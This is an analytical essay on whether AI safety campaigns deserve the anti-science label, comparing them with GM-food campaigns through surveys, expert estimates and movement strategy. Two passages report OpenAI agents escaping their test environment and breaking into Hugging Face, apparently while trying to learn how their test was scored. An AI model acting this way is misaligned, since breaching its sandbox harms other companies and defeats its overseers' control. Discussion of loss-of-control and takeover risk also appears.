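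Some survey results support the campaigns' critics. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding the research, 55 percent of researchers answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", though a researcher can believe this and still think AI is dangerous. Researchers also view AI more favourably than the public does, as scientists did with GM food. In the 2024 survey, 9 percent of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent in a British public survey. But in a Pew survey that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic than the public and still shared its wish for more regulation.

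### Whether a catastrophe is likely

Most researchers in 2023 did not think AI was likely, in the ordinary sense of the word, to cause human extinction. Their median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave 0.38 percent.

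Prominent individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from less than 0.01 percent, by Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton has put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction, so his figure is not directly comparable with Hinton's. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

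In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported in September that Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Campaigners sometimes choose the figures that suit them. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt, cites a 2022 survey in which 48 percent of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. In a much larger survey a year later, the share was 38 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, cites the newer figure as support for a "broad consensus" that the threat is significant. The 58 percent who gave such an outcome at least a 5 percent chance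 would have been better evidence, although that share is still far below the level of agreement among scientists about GM food.

People drawn to the subject can also be far more pessimistic than the typical researcher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that, before an event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was between 40 and 60 percent. The question was worded slightly differently from the 2023 survey's, but probably not differently enough to explain so large a gap. A campaigner who calls extinction probable has some eminent allies but goes well beyond what most researchers said in 2023.

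### Why some researchers are sceptical

Some sceptics doubt that current methods will lead to machines as capable as people. In a 2025 report, 76 percent of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. This finding is less reassuring now because AI has advanced quickly since then and developers use new methods as well as larger models.

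LeCun accepts that machines will eventually surpass people but expects them to remain controllable. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build in goals and safeguards, then improve them by trial and error, as they did with jet engines. His opponents answer that a system might seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and that trial and error works only if people survive the first serious failure.

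The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", and O'Donovan and colleagues think this view fits their survey. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that businesses and governments take decades to adopt even very useful inventions, as they did with electricity, and that this delay leaves time to notice and correct problems. This is a strong argument against predictions of sudden change across the economy. It is less reassuring about accidents inside AI companies, which use their newest systems before anyone else does.

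Others doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. In June 2026 Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and urged companies to consider slowing down or pausing, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). Georgia Tech computing professor Mark Riedl complained that the big companies were joining a "hype train". Anthropic had cited the growing share of code that AI writes as evidence, but mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that this showed a helpful tool and not "a great leap".

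Writing code is only part of research, and AI companies benefit if investors think their products are powerful. The newsletter The Attack Surface acknowledges that incentive, but after interviewing 25 researchers at AI companies and universities, its author concluded that self-improvement was "no longer safe to dismiss as promotional hype".

### Whether to slow down or pause

In 2023 researchers were divided on how fast AI should advance. Grace and colleagues asked them what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 39 percent faster progress. Only 5 percent chose "much slower".

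Expert opinion may have changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The weight of this result depends on who answered and how the question was worded. The figure combines researchers who want slower development with those who want it stopped, so it is not evidence that a majority supports a pause.

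The public letters differ in the same way. In March 2023 Bengio, Elon Musk and many others signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, but the companies did not pause. In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly everything. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did politicians, religious leaders and celebrities, so the total number of signatures is a poor measure of expert opinion.

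The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) have more direct knowledge of the technology. By late July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) soon reported a higher count. The signatories warned that AI could begin to improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. But they asked the American government only to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of AI development, so someone could sign and still oppose using those tools now.

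In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Knowing how AI works does not settle whether a pause would help. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the Trump administration objects that China would not pause. AI researchers have no special authority on that question, just as plant geneticists have none on seed patents. Believing that AI will be powerful also doesn't reliably lead people to support caution. In the 2024 survey, researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

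### Tests of food and incidents with AI agents

GM foods already exist, so assessors can test them, and whole populations have eaten them for years. A poll of scientists on GM food is only a guide to what expert reviews have found. The strongest claims about AI concern systems that nobody has built, and no experiment can measure how often a superintelligence would cause extinction. Poll estimates are therefore a large part of the evidence on AI extinction, alongside theoretical arguments and tests of weaker systems.

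This makes the AI safety campaigners' case harder to refute as well as harder to prove. Opponents of GM food could say that harm would appear later, but each year of ordinary use weakened that argument. Years of safe use of one AI model are much less reassuring about its successor, which may be able to do things the old one could not. A sceptic can fairly ask what evidence would persuade the campaigners that they were wrong.

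Incidents provide some direct evidence of AI risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, later wrote that a "genuine loss of control event" was entirely possible if nobody acted.

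As with StarLink maize, safeguards that should have contained a product failed. Nobody showed that StarLink had made anyone ill, but the agents did compromise another company's systems. The evaluator METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. The incident shows that agents can cross boundaries while pursuing an ordinary goal, as safety researchers had long warned. It is much weaker evidence that a future system would escape permanently or cause human extinction.

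## The anti-science charge against AI safety campaigns, 2023 to 2026

Critics of AI safety campaigns often compare them with the campaigns against nuclear power and GM crops. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, made the nuclear comparison in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). He blamed oil companies for spreading fear of nuclear power, and said the result was more air pollution and millions of early deaths. He warned that an "anti-AI coalition" could likewise deprive people of the benefits of AI. As with delayed GM crops, it is hard to say how much of the harm came from fear, because nuclear plants were also expensive to build.

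Others mention GM crops directly. *Environmental activists’ doomsday pessimism undermines agricultural biotechnology*, published by the pro-GM Genetic Literacy Project, treats fear of AI and fear of crop biotechnology as parts of one "precautionary era". A similar warning appeared on a forum for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good and have funded much AI safety research. A commenter under *What is the risk level above which you’d be OK with pausing AI?* said that environmentalists had damaged their own cause by opposing nuclear power and GM crops, and blamed "bad epistemics" (poor habits of reasoning).

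Some critics make the charge outright. Internet of Bugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, objects that people who warn about superintelligence use ambiguous definitions. In the letter *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng wrote that AI takeover scenarios rest "less on science than science fiction". Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, call the reaction to AI a "technopanic", an intense public and political response to a new technology.

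The comparison with GM food is weak in one important respect, because no major expert review has found that advanced AI will be safe. But campaigners can't claim a scientific consensus either. A critic in the forum discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* argued that PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, was wrong to copy the climate movement because scientists do not agree about AI safety as they do about climate change.

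### Regulatory capture

Another charge is that safety warnings help large AI companies. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested laws requiring risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry shaping the rules to suit itself. He said the requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

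In September Sacks had said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he wanted the companies to slow down voluntarily and preferred product liability to a system of government approval. Liability can deter ordinary harms because it lets injured people sue, but it protects poorly against a catastrophe that no company could pay for and that might leave nobody alive to sue.

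Some people who support regulation also worry about capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. In a Halloween letter, *Exaggerated fear of AI is causing real harm*, Ng had argued that licences for large models would hinder open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and change.

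Sacks's argument about cost resembles the complaint that expensive safety tests kept universities and small firms out of GM crops. Lawmakers could exempt small models, but safety advocates also worry about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A rule that a company has an interest in should be examined closely, but it may still be useful. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases, which could cost Anthropic a great deal.

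The anti-science charge fits AI companies better than it fits the protesters. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, said that "we shouldn't trust industry" and criticised safety advocates who regard some AI companies as the "good guys".

### How campaigners answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, deny that they are against technology. In *Are you anti-technology?*, on the book's website, they say they publicly support nuclear energy and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. They would also let informed customers risk their own lives on a dangerous invention, and they think industrialisation was worth the lung cancer that London's coal smoke caused. They make an exception for superintelligence because they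 expect it to kill everyone.

Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has joined several AI protests, takes a similar view of GM crops. When a reader complained that a study by Harrison had not called Europe's rules a mistake, Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated the crops and that the scientific consensus was that they were safe. Such answers show that a person can fear AI without fearing new technology in general. Whether that person is right about AI is a separate question, just as Mark Lynas's past as a campaigner did not settle whether GM food was safe.

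PauseAI also rejects the label "doomer", which critics use for people who expect AI to destroy humanity. The group says in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* that a pause is achievable by democratic means and that violence is unacceptable.

The forum post *Red teaming existential risk from AI* offers a different, psychological explanation for the fear. It compares public unease about AI with unease about nuclear fission and genetic engineering, and suggests that people overvalue what they already have and avoid uncertainty. This may explain some of the public's worry, but it is a less convincing explanation of why researchers who have spent their careers building AI are worried.

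### A study of GM protests as a model for AI

In a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, Harrison examined whether protests could bring about a pause in American AI development, as they had helped to stop GM approvals in Europe. The study drew on 70 to 80 hours of reading about GM crops and a survey of six historians. Harrison spent only ten more hours researching social movements, and was less confident about the lessons for AI. Harrison also disclosed having taken part in AI protests.

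A companion post, *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), estimated that protest had raised the probability of Europe's de facto moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. The range allows for other causes, such as mad cow disease, but it is a personal judgement that no data can confirm. The post also rejected comparing PauseAI to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The Luddites were defending their own jobs, while most PauseAI protesters fear a future catastrophe.

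The longer study drew three main lessons from the GM protests:

- **Trigger events** can change opinion quickly even if they have no logical connection with the technology. Harrison's examples were mad cow disease, the first GM imports and Dolly the sheep. For AI, a strike by safety researchers or mass redundancies might have a similar effect.
- **Allies in power** matter a great deal. Green parties in government had helped the GM campaigners, but no governing party wanted to pause AI. Harrison considered this the main obstacle, and suggested an alliance with artists who were suing AI companies over copyright.
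- **Injustice** moves people more than probabilities do. Harrison advised campaigners to talk less about a 10 percent chance of extinction and more about executives who admit the danger and carry on.

The study also advised against attacking the supply of computer chips.

Several of its premises are now out of date. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders has warned about extinction, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep AI under human control. But VandeHei and Allen found that Congress had passed no new law in the 11 weeks after the companies' statements. AI campaigners now have powerful sympathisers, but nobody in government has blocked the technology for them the way French ministers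 blocked GM crops in 1999.

Harrison also thought that AI companies were probably spending no more on lobbying than biotechnology companies had in the 1990s. The biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. By the spring of 2026, a single network of pro-AI political funds called Leading the Future claimed to have raised $140 million, of which it had reported more than $75 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

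Harrison wrote that AI had not yet had a trigger event. The best candidate so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Unlike mad cow disease, the break-in involved the technology under debate.

### Whether to build a mass movement

Harrison's advice to look for allies is now the subject of a larger dispute. Some campaigners want to unite with people who dislike AI because of jobs, data centres, surveillance or harm to children. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that the climate movement's many factions could work together because they agreed on one goal. De Simone said PauseAI US welcomed people with any concern about AI if they accepted its solutions.

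One argument for this strategy is that few people join campaigns about extinction. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, and in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, argued that Congress would legislate in any case and that organised groups would shape the result. If safety campaigners stayed away, their concerns would be left out.

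*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, gives the most detailed reply. Leicht predicted in September 2025 that grievances over jobs, the environment and technology companies would take over a mass movement for AI safety. Politicians could then satisfy its members with popular laws that did little about catastrophic risk. He also argued that useful safety policies change too quickly for a mass movement to follow. If one had formed to demand a halt at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, its demand would already have been unworkable. Nobody can measure whether a law has made extinction less likely, so AI safety campaigners cannot adjust their tactics by results, as road safety campaigners can by counting deaths.

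Leicht thought an organised movement could even weaken existing public support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he believed opposition to the ban had impressed them because it looked spontaneous. If donors built a movement, opponents could dismiss all public concern as paid for. He preferred small groups with specific aims, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

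Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who works on AI safety, told Transformer that people who understand AI poorly would overwhelm a broad alliance, citing disputes over data centres' water use. Rogers answered that some experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects.

The GM campaigns support parts of both arguments. Environmentalists, consumer groups and organic farmers opposed the crops for different reasons, but they could all demand that governments stop approving them. A pause in AI development is a similarly simple demand. But the rules that GM campaigners won lasted for decades and also covered Golden Rice, which had little to do with weedkillers or corporate control of seed. This is close to Leicht's fear of a movement that cannot adjust its demands.

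Campaigners also risk being blamed for the actions of people they do not control. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane blamed "doomers" and their rhetoric, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026).

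### Where the label could fit

Campaigners would deserve to be called anti-science if they kept making claims after learning that the evidence did not support them. Some have overstated their case. PauseAI claimed in a flyer that "the CEOs of every major AI company" had warned of extinction, citing the 2023 statement, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had not signed it. In the same flyer, PauseAI acknowledged that there was "not complete consensus" and named Yann LeCun as a dissenter, which was more candid than much of the campaigning against GM food.

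Yudkowsky has also been wrong about dates. In the early 2000s he expected his own institute to build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010", according to Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. The failed forecast doesn't refute his present argument, but it is a good reason to doubt his confidence. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of his book with Soares, finds a gap in the argument itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue at length that a superintelligence could destroy humanity and would almost surely want something that led it to do so. But they barely defend the underlying assumption that any superintelligence built soon would necessarily have long-term goals of its own.

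Campaigners can also be tempted to use weak evidence. The book's website, for example, cites the smaller and more alarming of two surveys of AI researchers. Some advocates of a mass movement also see drawbacks in correcting their allies. One argued in 2026 that disputing the public's claims about data centres did AI safety more harm than good, but also called correcting misconceptions important. A campaign that left errors uncorrected because they helped its cause would be repeating one of the worst habits of the GM campaigns.

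Opponents of GM food often talked about risk when their objection was to corporate power. AI campaigners whose main concern is extinction may be tempted to talk about other issues instead. Ng wrote that a British group had tested messages and found that warnings of extinction largely failed, while warnings about AI in warfare and damage to the environment worked better. John Sherman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Transformer that extinction was his main concern but that campaigners had to "take side roads to get to the destination". Campaigning this way is honest if they believe what they say about jobs or data centres and tell their allies what they ultimately want.

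Critics overstate their case as well. The Genetic Literacy Project republished an article saying that most AI experts see "no scientific support" for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Nearly half of the researchers who answered the main question in the 2023 survey put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10 percent or more, though the question was not about imminent danger. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses* reasonably objected that breaking into Hugging Face was not the same as attacking a power station. It also said that most critical infrastructure in the United States is physically separated from the internet, though in 2023 hackers took over equipment at a Pennsylvania water utility through an internet connection.
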